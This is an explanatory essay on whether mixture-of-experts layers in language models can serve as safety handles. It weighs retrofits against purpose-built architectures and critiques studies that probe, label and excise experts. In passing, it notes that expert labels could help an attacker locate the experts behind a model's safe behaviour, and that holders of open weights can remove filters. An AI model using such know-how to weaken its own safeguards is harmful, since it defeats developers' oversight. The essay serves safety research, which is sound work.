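# Can safety-useful modularity be built on architectures adopted for efficiency?

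## Mixture-of-experts layers and the two research strategies

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a neural-network design in which one layer holds many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and only a few run on any given input. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the idea to 1991, when Jacobs and colleagues proposed a gating network that divides inputs among local experts. All the experts usually ran on every input, so each additional expert required more computation. In 2017, Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few experts that the gating network scored highest for each input. Most large open-weight language models (those whose parameters anyone may download) now work this way.

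Developers chose mixture-of-experts layers to save computation. Some safety researchers are interested in them because, if a network already comes in parts, people might be able to inspect the parts separately or delete the ones that hold dangerous knowledge. One group works on retrofits, which keep or slightly alter a design that developers already use. Another proposes purpose-built architectures, designed mainly so that people can read or remove their components. The choice between these strategies depends on how the layer works and why developers keep using it.

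### From the feed-forward layer to the mixture of experts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The transformer, the standard architecture for such models, passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer, which works on each token's vector separately. In its simplest form the feed-forward layer multiplies the vector x by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function σ to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length:

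FFN(x) = W₂ σ(W₁ x)

A dense model uses every entry of W₁ and W₂ to process every token. An MoE layer replaces this single feed-forward network with N of them, E₁ to E_N. *A Comprehensive Survey of Mixture-of-Experts* (Mu and Lin, 2025) gives two reasons why designers usually replace the feed-forward layer and leave attention alone. Feed-forward layers account for a large share of a transformer's computation, and in trained dense models only some of their units are active at once, so much of that computation already goes unused.

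The router, a small learned component, decides which experts process a token. In current open-weight models it is normally a single linear map, as *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) sets out:

s = W_r x + b

The matrix W_r has one row per expert. Expert i's score sᵢ is the dot product of its row with the token's vector, plus a constant, so it measures how far the vector points in a direction that the router has learned for that expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the rest. It then converts the k surviving scores into positive weights gᵢ that add up to one, usually with the softmax function (raise e to each score, then divide by the total), and outputs the weighted sum

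y = Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(x), with i running over the k selected experts.

If four experts have scores 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0, and k is 2, the layer selects the first and third experts. Their weights are e²/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and e¹/(e² + e¹) ≈ 0.27, so the output is 0.73 E₁(x) + 0.27 E₃(x), and the second and fourth experts are not run. Some models apply the softmax to all N scores before the selection, which changes the weights but not which experts are selected.

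Many recent models add shared experts, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. The layer adds their outputs directly to the sum. The experts that the router chooses between are called routed experts. According to *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), shared experts capture features common to all text, leaving routed experts to learn specialised ones. This division is as much a design intention as a finding, and experiments are needed to establish what routed experts actually learn.

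The word "expert" can mislead, because nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as chemistry or French. An expert's speciality, if it has one, develops during training, because only the experts that the router selects for a token learn from it. Developers add load-balancing rules that spread tokens over the experts so that a few do not receive them all. Each layer also has its own experts and router, so the fifth expert in one layer has no particular connection with the fifth expert in the next.

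### Why developers adopt the design, and how widely

If a layer has 256 routed experts and runs 8 of them per token, each token uses 3.1% of the routed experts. Doubling the number of experts to 512 while still running 8 would double the parameters stored in them but leave the arithmetic per token almost unchanged, adding only 256 router scores. Doubling the parameters of a dense layer would also double its arithmetic per token. Sparse MoE models are attractive because they "decouple total model capacity from computation and serving cost per token", as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) puts it.

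GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, uses this configuration plus one shared expert. Its technical report, *GLM-5* (2026), lists 744 billion total parameters, of which 40 billion are active for any one token. The active share is 5.4%, higher than the 3.1% of routed experts selected, because attention, the shared expert and some other components run for every token. Li gives a rough formula: active parameters ≈ always-on parameters + (k/N) × routed parameters. For GLM-5, this implies roughly 17 billion always-on parameters and 727 billion in the routed experts.

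*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a smaller model with 23 MoE layers. Each layer has 128 routed experts, of which 6 run for each token, and one shared expert twice as wide as a routed one. Each routed expert consists of two 2,688 by 1,856 matrices, so it has 9,977,856 parameters. Together, the routed experts hold 29.4 billion of the model's 31.7 billion parameters (about 93%), but they account for only 1.4 billion of the 3.3 billion parameters active for a given token (42%).

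The extra stored parameters improve capability. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compares a dense model with a standard MoE model, each with one billion active parameters and trained on 130 billion tokens from the same mixture of data. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the dense model scored 33.0 and the MoE model 37.5. Across five tasks that require written answers, the dense model averaged 41.5 and the MoE model 51.0. The models are small and the training runs short, but the comparison holds fixed the things that usually differ between published models.

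MoE layers reduce arithmetic but not memory use. The MoE model in that comparison had 14 billion parameters in total, and as Wang and colleagues point out, inactive experts must still sit in the processors' memory, since the next token may be routed to them. Large models also spread their experts over many processors, which adds traffic between them. A company that serves millions of users on big clusters can handle the memory and traffic demands, but someone running a model on a laptop often cannot, which is one reason dense models are still used.

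The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two further open-weight models, Pro and Flash, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The table compares them with the other two models, using percentages calculated by division.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Share of routed experts | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1.6% | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
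| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 2.3% | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% |
| GLM-5 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% |
| The Indic-first model | 128 | 6 | 4.7% | 31.7 billion | 3.3 billion | 10.4% |

Each of these models also has one shared expert per MoE layer. The trend towards many small experts is recent. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model that Li dates to 2024, had 8 experts per layer and ran 2 of them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an MoE layer in each of its 61 blocks, so anyone who wants to know what each routed expert does has 23,424 to examine.

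Developers of closed models mostly do not publish such figures. Google DeepMind is a partial exception. Its card for Gemini 3 Pro describes the model as a sparse mixture of experts but gives no number of experts or parameter counts, and *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the card for the model's successor, refers readers to the earlier card for the architecture. Outside researchers who want to test a safety method on experts therefore have to use open-weight models, and applying their results to closed models relies on a reasonable guess that the two are similar. Even among open models, adoption is not universal, and Google DeepMind released its Gemma 4 family in both dense and MoE versions.

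### Safety handles

A safety handle is a part of a model, or of its output, through which people can read, restrict or remove something specific. Experts are candidates because the architecture already separates them from one another. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, list the properties that matter: software can address each expert separately, developers can add new experts to a finished model, a trainable router controls which tokens reach each expert, and developers can remove chosen experts before delivering the model. In a dense feed-forward layer, nothing in the design separates one group of matrix rows or columns from the others.

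People want three different things from a handle, and a part that serves one of them may be useless for another.

Reading is the least demanding. An expert, or a recurring group of experts, must be active on inputs that a person can describe, so that an observer can learn something about what the model is processing from the router's choices. Mu and Lin mention this as a benefit of MoE models beyond efficiency. A monosemantic expert, which responds to a single concept, would be ideal, because an observer can infer much less from the activity of a polysemantic expert, which responds to several unrelated concepts. The expert need not be the only place where the model stores the relevant knowledge.

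Removal works well only if the unwanted knowledge is confined, or nearly confined, to experts that do little else. Excision, the deletion of a module or a set of experts before release, is mechanically easy. The developer deletes the expert's matrices and its row in the router, and the top-k selection then picks from the remaining experts. But the model keeps the knowledge if other experts hold copies of it, and it gets worse at ordinary chemistry if the deleted expert also helped with that. Deleting routed experts also leaves attention and the shared experts untouched, and in the Indic-first model 58% of the active parameters lie outside the routed experts. The case for excision is strongest with open-weight models. Jin and colleagues argue that users who have the weights can remove external safeguards such as filters, so the knowledge itself has to be absent.

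The third use is to give different users different capabilities. A developer might want a biosecurity laboratory to have the full model and the public to have a version without its most dangerous knowledge. Training two separate models would cost roughly twice as much as training one. With a removable set of experts, one model could serve both groups, provided that it works well with and without those experts. Destroying the knowledge would be enough for the public version, but to serve the laboratory, the removable experts must hold the dangerous capability in working order and the developer must be able to put them back.

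### The argument for retrofits

The case for building on adopted designs runs as follows.

1. Developers reject safety methods that cost noticeable capability or that require a new pretraining design.
2. MoE layers have already passed developers' tests of cost and capability, at the largest scale.
3. MoE layers contain safety handles, or researchers can add them without undoing what made the design attractive.

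A handle built on MoE layers is therefore more likely to be used than an equally good handle that needs a new architecture.

The claim about what developers reject is inferred from their incentives, not from a documented list of refusals. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text, took 33 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 28.5 trillion for GLM-5. An academic test of a new design may use one trillion, as the largest runs in *EMO* did, so a developer who adopts the design has to risk a far larger run on that result. Even familiar designs can become unstable to train at that scale. The DeepSeek team reports sudden spikes in the training loss. It traced them to extreme values in the MoE layers, and the routing seemed to make them worse. The team found two remedies that worked but says it does not fully understand why. Such a team has reason to be wary of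 an unfamiliar architecture whose main selling point is that outsiders can interpret it.

But the same model shows that the premise is too strong. In one generation, DeepSeek changed its attention mechanism, the connections between its blocks and the algorithm that updates the weights. Developers do accept new pretraining designs when they expect to gain from them. The argument should rest on the narrower claim that they will not accept a new design whose only benefit is safety. That could stop being true if a law or a large customer made removable knowledge a condition of release.

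Retrofits can also be applied to models that have already been trained. Jin and colleagues observe that SGTM and GRAM, which confine chosen knowledge to designated modules as a model first learns it, require training from scratch and cannot be applied to a finished model, where that knowledge is already spread throughout the network. Capable open-weight models already exist, and only a retrofit can add this kind of modularity to them.

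There is also a gap between the second premise and the third. The ordinary MoE layer passed the developers' tests, but a researcher who adds experts, alters the router or changes the training objective creates a somewhat different design that has to pass them again. The smaller the change, the more the original test results apply to the new design, so "retrofit" is a matter of degree. Interpreting the experts in a released model changes nothing, whereas a new routing rule that has to be in place from the start of pretraining requires about as much work from the developer as a new architecture.

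The case for retrofitting standard MoE layers would be stronger if a handle worked in a large production model with little or no loss on general tests, and survived the further training that users routinely do on open models. A developer shipping such a handle would be even better evidence, since the argument is about adoption. The strategy would have little basis if the experts in ordinary models turned out not to correspond to anything a person would want to read or delete, or if altering them to be useful cost as much as a new design. A purpose-built architecture that matched the standard MoE layer on cost and capability would also weaken the case, because developers would then have no reason to prefer the retrofit.

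### The erosion argument

Suppose that the retrofit works on today's models. A sceptic can still doubt that it will work on the next ones:

1. Developers change their architectures in order to lower cost or raise capability.
2. A safety handle in an adopted design is a by-product, and none of the quantities that developers optimise includes it.
3. Further optimisation therefore has no reason to preserve the handle.

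The sceptic concludes from this that continued pressure for efficiency will remove any feature that is useful for safety but not required for efficiency. The argument is general, and some researchers have the same worry about chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

The conclusion does not follow as stated. Having no reason to keep a feature does not give developers a reason to remove it, and by-products can last a long time when there is no pressure to eliminate them. The sceptic needs a further premise, either that efficiency conflicts with keeping the feature or that developers make so many changes that they will sooner or later remove an unprotected feature by accident.

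Both versions have some support. Li describes a standing tension in MoE design that is potentially a direct conflict, since useful specialisation may be uneven but the hardware runs fastest when every expert has the same amount of work. DeepSeek-V4 is an example of loss by accident. Its first three MoE layers do not learn which experts to use. Instead, a fixed hash function, which is a rule for turning one number into another, assigns experts according to the token's identity alone. The word "culture", if it is a single token, goes to the same experts in a laboratory protocol as in a review of an exhibition. An observer trying to infer a text's topic from the choice of experts would learn nothing from those layers beyond the vocabulary. The earlier DeepSeek-V3 had dense layers in that position, so strictly speaking no handle was lost, but the change shows how freely developers redesign routing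 for reasons unrelated to safety.

DeepSeek's later training stages are also suggestive. The company trains separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trains one unified model to imitate them all. The developer merges these temporarily separate capabilities because it wants a single model as its product. It has a practical reason to give up this handle, since keeping the specialists apart would mean serving several very large models. The example still illustrates the second premise, because the separation has no value to the developer after training.

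Other evidence counts against the erosion argument. DeepSeek-V4 changes much of DeepSeek-V3's design but keeps its basic MoE framework with only minor adjustments, so the boundaries between experts, which excision depends on, have survived. Developers have a reason to keep these boundaries because they help make the model cheap. Efficiency may even require more separation than current models have. Wang and colleagues want groups of experts that work independently, mainly so that people whose hardware has limited memory can load only the group they need. If demand for this grew, developers would have a commercial reason to build something that safety researchers also want. The erosion argument is therefore weaker as a reason to expect separate experts to disappear than as a reason to doubt that they will be usefully separated, with different subjects' knowledge in different experts.

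Testing the argument requires comparisons over time or between settings. The most direct evidence would come from measuring one handle in the same way across successive generations of a developer's models. A steady decline would support the argument, and stability or improvement would count against it. But successive models also differ in data, size and later training. Pairs of models that differ in a single efficiency setting, such as the number of experts or the rule for balancing them, would be better evidence of the cause, though researchers can usually afford to train them only at small scale. Neither kind of study can show that a handle has eroded unless someone first established that it existed. Experts that were never readable are a problem for the retrofit strategy, but not evidence of erosion.

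The argument also applies, less directly, to purpose-built architectures, because a developer that adopted one would keep optimising it like any other. But in such a design the structure useful for safety is usually an explicit part of the training objective or the layout, so removing it takes a deliberate decision that colleagues, auditors or regulators could notice. When that structure is only a by-product, it can disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. How much this difference matters depends on whether any developer adopts a purpose-built design, and advocates of retrofits are most pessimistic about that.

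## Reading the experts of ordinary models

The simplest retrofit is to leave a released model unchanged and try to work out what each expert does. This requires nothing from the developer, but it is useful only if the experts of ordinary models are readable. There is a theoretical reason to expect them to be more readable than dense layers, and several groups have tested this.

### Superposition

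A feed-forward layer's neurons are the numbers it computes between its input and output matrices. Researchers call a recognisable property of the input a feature. A network would be easy to read if each neuron responded to one feature, but most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains this as a kind of compression, called superposition. A model may need to represent more features than it has neurons. It can do this by representing each feature as a direction in the space of neuron activations, which can hold more directions than there are neurons if the directions only have to be nearly perpendicular.

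Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with the first lying along the first neuron. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU, a non-linear function that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns these into 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the layer understates both. But if each feature appears independently on 1% of inputs, two or more coincide on only about 3 inputs in 10,000, so the layer can represent the extra feature with few errors. The individual neurons are harder to interpret, however, because the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

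Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress 20 synthetic features into 5 dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually present, the network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it represented more of them, with some interference. Many features of real text are very rare. For example, a language model may store facts about a minor public figure who accounts for far fewer than one token in a million.

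### Why experts might need less of it

Superposition saves neurons, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the scarce resource is computation. In a dense layer, saving neurons also saves computation, since every neuron runs on every token. An MoE layer runs only some of its neurons on each token, so neurons that deal with German need not run on French text. Such a model can have more neurons, each dedicated to one feature, without a matching increase in computation. Elhage and colleagues therefore expected MoE models to have less superposition. They offered this as a reason to think that a competitive model without superposition was possible, but did not claim that MoE models were the right way to build one.

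In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) tested the prediction on the same kind of toy network, this time with 100 features. The dense network had 20 hidden dimensions. The MoE networks had the same total, divided into 4 experts of 5 dimensions, 10 of 2, or 20 of 1. The dense network packed the most features into each dimension, and features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. The dense network also reconstructed the features more accurately than any of the MoE networks, although the gap narrowed with more experts. Part of the gap arose because the MoE networks did less computation, using only four or five of their dimensions on each input.

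The result supports the prediction with some qualifications. The share of experts that ran stayed between 20% and 25% in this comparison, so it shows the effect of dividing a network more finely, not of sparser routing. Chaudhari and colleagues varied the sparsity only in tiny networks with two or three features, where more experts again meant less superposition. They also call a feature "monosemantic" if it is free of interference from other features, even if it is spread over several neurons. In another set of toy networks, started from ordinary random weights, 461 of 1,000 experts had no monosemantic feature even by that looser standard. They say it is uncertain how far any of this carries over to real models.

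There is also some evidence that dense layers contain specialised parts that their architecture doesn't make explicit. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) found that sparse mixtures of experts can closely imitate the middle layers of small dense language models.

### Probing real models

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six MoE language models with six dense ones. They used k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons a simple classifier needs in order to detect a concept. For a concept such as "this token is in a LaTeX superscript", the procedure is:

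1. Collect 5,000 tokens, half with the property and half without.
2. Run the model and record the neuron activations in one component, meaning either one expert or one whole dense feed-forward layer. For an expert, keep only the tokens that the router sent to it.
3. For each neuron, take the difference between its average activation on tokens with the property and on tokens without it. Select the k neurons with the largest differences.
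4. Train a logistic regression (a standard yes-or-no classifier) on those k neurons, using 75% of the tokens, and test it on the other 25%.
5. Repeat for every component in the model and for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. For each concept and each k, report the layer that did best, which in an MoE model means the layer with the best expert.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it catches). If the classifier scores well with one neuron, the concept has a nearly dedicated neuron. If it scores poorly at k = 1 and well only with dozens of neurons, the concept is spread across many neurons, as expected under superposition.

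The 58 concepts comprised 16 parts of speech, 12 LaTeX properties, 20 programming constructs and 10 surface properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. Most concern grammar or format, and none is a subject like virology, the kind of concept someone looking for hazardous knowledge would need.

Herbst and colleagues paired MoE and dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, from the same family where they could. Experts scored higher than dense layers in all four categories of concept. The gap was widest at k = 1, where the experts were often close to a perfect score and the dense models did poorly on many concepts. But the MoE models in these pairs have far more parameters in total, which could by itself explain the advantage. To test this, Herbst and colleagues compared OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, with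 the dense OLMo-7B, which uses all 7 billion. OLMoE still did clearly better. This is the best control in the paper, but the two models are separate releases that weren't trained for this comparison, so differences in training may also have contributed.

### How far the design favours the experts

Two steps in the procedure treat experts and dense layers differently. First, the probes on an expert use only the tokens the router sent to it. This is defensible, because an expert does nothing on other tokens, and Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. But a dense layer's neurons have to pick out the concept among all the tokens. If a neuron in an expert would respond to both numerals and French verbs, but the router never sends French verbs to that expert, the probe will find a clean numeral detector.

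The filter can also upset the balance between positive and negative examples. A classifier that answers "yes" to everything has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p), where p is the share of tokens that have the property. With an even split, its F1 is 0.67. If the router sends an expert mostly numerals, so that p is 0.9, the same classifier scores 0.95 without having learned anything from the neurons. The paper does not describe rebalancing the examples after filtering. Such a high score would still be evidence about the router's choices, but not about whether the expert's neurons are monosemantic.

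The other difference is the number of layers or experts from which each model's best is chosen. Herbst and colleagues did let dense models use their best layer, and they scored every probe on tokens held out from its training. But OLMo-7B has 32 layers to choose from, while OLMoE has 1,024 experts. The table gives the counts for some of the models, calculated from the numbers of layers and experts they list.

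| Model | Share of experts run per token | Components probed per concept | Neurons in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B (dense) | – | 32 | 11,008 |
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | – | 36 | 9,728 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.25 | 256 | 14,336 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.125 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0625 | 6,144 | 768 |

The best of 6,144 noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of 36, even if the components are equally good. The paper describes only a training set and a test set, so the same tokens seem to have been used both to choose the best expert and to score it. Such luck could not produce near-perfect scores on a balanced test, but it could add to the effect of an unbalanced one. Choosing the expert on one set of tokens and scoring it on another would remove the problem. Cutting each dense layer into expert-sized blocks and testing the blocks on the tokens that one expert received would also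 remove it.

These doubts matter most for the paper's claim about sparsity. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6%. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparser routing makes neurons more monosemantic. Developers have been moving towards sparser routing to save computation. If sparser routing does have this effect, pressure for efficiency has been making experts more useful for safety, the opposite of what the erosion argument predicts.

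But the sparser models also had more chances to score well and noisier tests. With even routing, a Mixtral expert would get about 1,250 of the 5,000 tokens and a Qwen3 expert about 312, which leaves 78 for the test. Mixtral also has much wider experts, comes from a different developer, and was the only model run at reduced 8-bit precision. The toy experiments make the trend plausible, but separating its causes would require models trained alike except for the share of experts they run. Neurons in experts seem fairly likely to be less polysemantic than neurons in dense layers, but how much less, and whether sparser routing is the reason, is still uncertain.

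### Labels for whole experts

Even OLMoE has about a million expert neurons, so Herbst and colleagues also tried describing each expert as a whole. An expert selected by the router may still output almost nothing, so they measured its activity on a token as the length of its output vector multiplied by its routing weight. They then searched two million tokens of varied text for the 40 short passages on which each expert was most active. They gave a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, 20 of these passages and the words that the expert's output made more likely, and had it write a one-sentence label. To test the label, they had the same model use it to tell 10 of the remaining passages from 10 on which other experts in the layer had been active.

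The labels cover every expert in eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of Qwen3-30B-A3B and another MoE model, ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. Most had an F1 above 0.8, and Qwen3's often exceeded 0.9. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, another is active mainly in patents and legal documents, and a Qwen3 expert responds to the administrative geography of Iran.

However, these labels describe the experts at their most active. On average, an OLMoE expert would process 250,000 of the two million tokens, but both its label and the test of that label came from 40 passages that activated it most strongly. Elhage and colleagues noted that many neurons look interpretable at their strongest activations but respond to other things at weaker ones. The same could easily be true of experts. Some labels also failed outright. Gemini labelled one Qwen3 expert as dealing with philosophical, legal or logical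 propositions because its passages happened to mention Socrates and Murphy's law. The expert was active on explanations and causal reasoning about any subject, and the label matched only a fifth of the passages it should have.

To test whether the labelled experts affect the model's output, the authors took 30 experts from OLMoE, had Gemini write 20 test sentences for each based on its label, and checked the sentences by hand. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that it should promote. In "the elephant in the room", the second "the" is the trigger and "room" is the target. A transformer adds its components' outputs together, so one can estimate how much each expert directly raised the target word's score. In most cases, the tested expert was the largest contributor in its layer or at least among the top eight. In 80% of cases using sentences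 written for other experts, the router did not select the tested expert.

These figures are less impressive than they sound. OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts on each token, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. An expert picked at random would go unselected 87.5% of the time, so 80% is no better than chance. The useful evidence is that the router reliably selected the experts on sentences written for them, and that some were the top contributor. The paper calls the test causal, but the test only divides the credit for an output. It did not involve switching off any expert to see what the model would do without it.

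### Domains, tokens or tasks

Researchers disagree about what experts specialise in. The developers of OLMoE and DeepSeek's models have reported experts that favour broad domains such as code or biology. Studies of Mixtral and OpenMoE found that routing depended mostly on token identity or syntax. Herbst and colleagues think both accounts are incomplete and that experts carry out narrow tasks, which may happen to fall within one domain.

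Apart from the labels, the authors' evidence is a score, based on Jensen–Shannon divergence, for how far each expert's mix of words departs from its layer's average. They calculated it with the vocabulary grouped into between 10 and 5,000 clusters. In OLMoE's late layers, the experts scored much higher with 5,000 narrow clusters than with 10 broad ones, which the authors take as support for the idea that experts do narrow tasks. Part of this difference comes from the measure, because Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot increase when clusters are merged. Finer groupings therefore tend to score higher whatever the experts do. The authors compared each expert with a simulated one that draws its tokens at random, but this corrects for small samples and not for merging. The sharp rise in the score in the late layers is better evidence, since every layer uses the same number of clusters.

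Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, are more sceptical. They divided the 57 subjects of MMLU into nine domains and recorded the average routing weight of every expert in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. In each layer they looked for experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, then picked those with the best combination of high and steady rank. They call this group the Standing Committee, and it has two to five members in the layers they report in detail. In one deep layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, 4 of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight, and in a middle layer of Qwen3, 5 of 128 received 67%. Routing in OLMoE was less concentrated, at 30% to 44%. A committee formed among DeepSeek-V2-Lite's routed experts even though the model also has two shared experts that were meant to take over the general work.

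In the word-level analysis, certain articles, prepositions and question words repeatedly went to the same committee members in at least three domains. Technical terms were scattered over many experts, depending on the context. If this pattern holds, a developer who wanted to remove a model's knowledge of chemistry would have no obvious expert to delete.

By default, the paper measures routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same way whatever the subject, so similar routing at that point may reflect the format of the test. The paper reports supplementary results on ordinary web text, but its main percentages come from MMLU. The committee's membership also depends on how many experts run. Reducing OLMoE's setting from eight experts per token to six left only 39% of the original members in the committee.

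Wang, Xu and colleagues also suppressed the committee in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. The share of correct answers on MMLU fell from 39% to 12%, 9% or 3%, depending on the layer, and the share of questions with no answer rose from 3% to between 36% and 38%. These experts clearly matter. But a model that had lost only its knowledge would still guess right about a quarter of the time when it answered, and this one did worse, which suggests that the intervention damaged its ability to answer questions at all. They acknowledge that they did not compare this with suppressing random experts or others that the router uses equally often, so it is unclear how much of the damage is specific to the committee.

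Both sides of this dispute relied mainly on counting which experts the router selects. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, looked instead at what the experts contribute. They trained sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's output as a combination of a few features from a very large learned list, in this case about a million. The aim is to undo superposition by giving each feature its own slot. The activation of a feature is f = w·y + b, where y is the output of the MoE layer, w is a learned direction and b is a constant. Since y is the weighted sum of the expert outputs, this becomes

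f = Σ gᵢ (w·Eᵢ(x)) + b

and each term in the sum is one expert's contribution. The division is exact, although the autoencoder's own account of the layer is only approximate.

This was applied to layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with results averaged over 1.5 billion tokens. An expert dominates a feature if it supplies at least 20% of the contributions, compared with 0.8% if all 128 experts contributed equally. Between 57% and 62% of features had exactly one dominant expert, and between 85% and 93% had one or two. Routing weights don't fully explain this concentration. In layer 30, the most heavily weighted expert on a token received 23% of the weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51% of its activation.

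They then had GPT-5.5 describe up to 2,000 features for each expert in layer 30. For one expert, 86.7% of the descriptions concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% for a random sample from the other experts. The figures were 78.6% against 3.5% for an expert on front-end web code, 78.1% against 2.0% for geometry, and 59.1% against 6.7% for arithmetic and polynomials. These narrow specialties within code and mathematics support Herbst and colleagues, and the comparison with other experts makes the labels more convincing than those of Herbst and colleagues. However, the four are chosen examples, and another expert's label combined coding algorithms with musculoskeletal fitness.

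In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) think that such mixtures are the norm. They argue that unrelated features can share an expert, as they can share a neuron, because they rarely occur together and so rarely interfere. For each expert, they found the 20 autoencoder features that best predicted when the router would select it, and sorted the features into about 50 groups by meaning. If an expert covered one coherent domain, its 20 features should all be in one group. Random assignment would spread them over 16.6 groups on average. The actual averages were 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in one of OLMoE. These are closer to the random average than to one, which suggests that a short label will usually leave out much of what an expert does. Expecting a single group is rather strict, though, since a broad domain such as medicine might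 cover several of the 50.

The disagreement is partly about what each group measured. Zhuo and colleagues asked which features an expert writes into the layer's output, while Lasy and colleagues asked which features predict that the router will select it. An expert could be selected for many reasons even if most of what is distinctive in its output concerns one theme. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) offers an explanation for why studies of routing vary so much. It attributes an expert's use to the geometry of the vectors that reach its layer. The router sends similar vectors to the same experts, so routing follows subject matter only where the vectors are grouped by subject matter, and this changes with depth.

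Experts in ordinary models seem to specialize, mostly in things much narrower than school subjects, and many seem to have several unrelated specialities. Common words and formatting account for much of the routing. The best evidence that experts can be cleanly labelled comes from one layer of one model.

### From a label to a removal

An auditor could use the labels to decide which experts to examine, or to set an alarm for when a particular combination of experts is active. Someone would still have to measure how often such an alarm misses hazardous text or goes off on harmless text, because none of these studies did. Herbst and colleagues recommend treating labels as tentative summaries and checking them by removing experts and by testing on unfamiliar text. They also warn that the labels could help an attacker find the experts that matter for a model's safe behaviour.

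A label does not make a capability removable, and the work of Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, suggests that a subject's knowledge is often neither confined to a few experts nor kept apart from other subjects. For nine kinds of text, including medicine, mathematics and code, they ranked the neurons in six MoE models by the size of their contribution to the output. They took the top 6.25% in each layer. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%, so there is real specialisation among neurons. But only 28% to 40% of the neurons selected for one kind of text were exclusive to it. (Some of the sharing was between two formats of the same subject, such as multiple-choice and written medical questions.)

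On average, between 13% and 23% of a layer's experts held 66% to 83% of those exclusive neurons, but the same experts also served other domains. Deleting the experts that hold most of the medical neurons would remove a lot of medicine along with parts of other subjects, and would leave the medical neurons in other experts. Zhou and colleagues cut a quarter of the neurons and kept 91% to 98% of the models' performance, but they chose neurons across all the experts, using a method designed to preserve every domain rather than remove one.

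Zhuo and colleagues hypothesize that removing an expert should mainly affect the features it dominates, but they leave this for others to test. Even if they are right, an autoencoder can split one concept into several features with different dominant experts, so a concept may depend on several experts even when each of its features depends on only one. Removing experts is also likely to harm other capabilities, since the performance of ordinary MoE models collapses when only a subset of their experts is kept. Reading the experts takes little enough compute to do on any open-weight model, but a developer who wants to delete the knowledge stored in them will probably have to change how the model learns to use them.

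## How load-balancing rules change what experts specialise in

Developers adopted load-balancing rules for cost and stability, but the rules also shape how a model learns to use its experts. Depending on how much text a developer balances over, these rules can leave experts free to specialise in subjects or almost prevent it. Common practice has changed in recent years, so load balancing also lets us test the erosion argument within a single design.

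### Why developers balance the load

A router without balancing tends to overuse a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens early in training gets more updates and improves, so the router sends it still more. The other experts learn little, and their parameters are wasted. In *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*, Hou and Yurtsever (2026) trained models with 64 experts per layer, 8 of which ran on each token, first on seven kinds of text and then only on code. Without balancing, 24% of the experts ended up with less than a hundredth of an even share of tokens. The busiest expert in a layer processed 89% of the tokens on average, compared with 12.5% under even use.

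An uneven load wastes processor time when the experts are spread over many processors. If one expert has seven times its fair share of work, the other processors have to wait for the one that holds it. In this experiment, the imbalance had little visible effect on the quality of the model. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better), was 3.23 without balancing and 3.21 or 3.22 with it. The unbalanced model was trained only once, and a longer run might show a larger difference.

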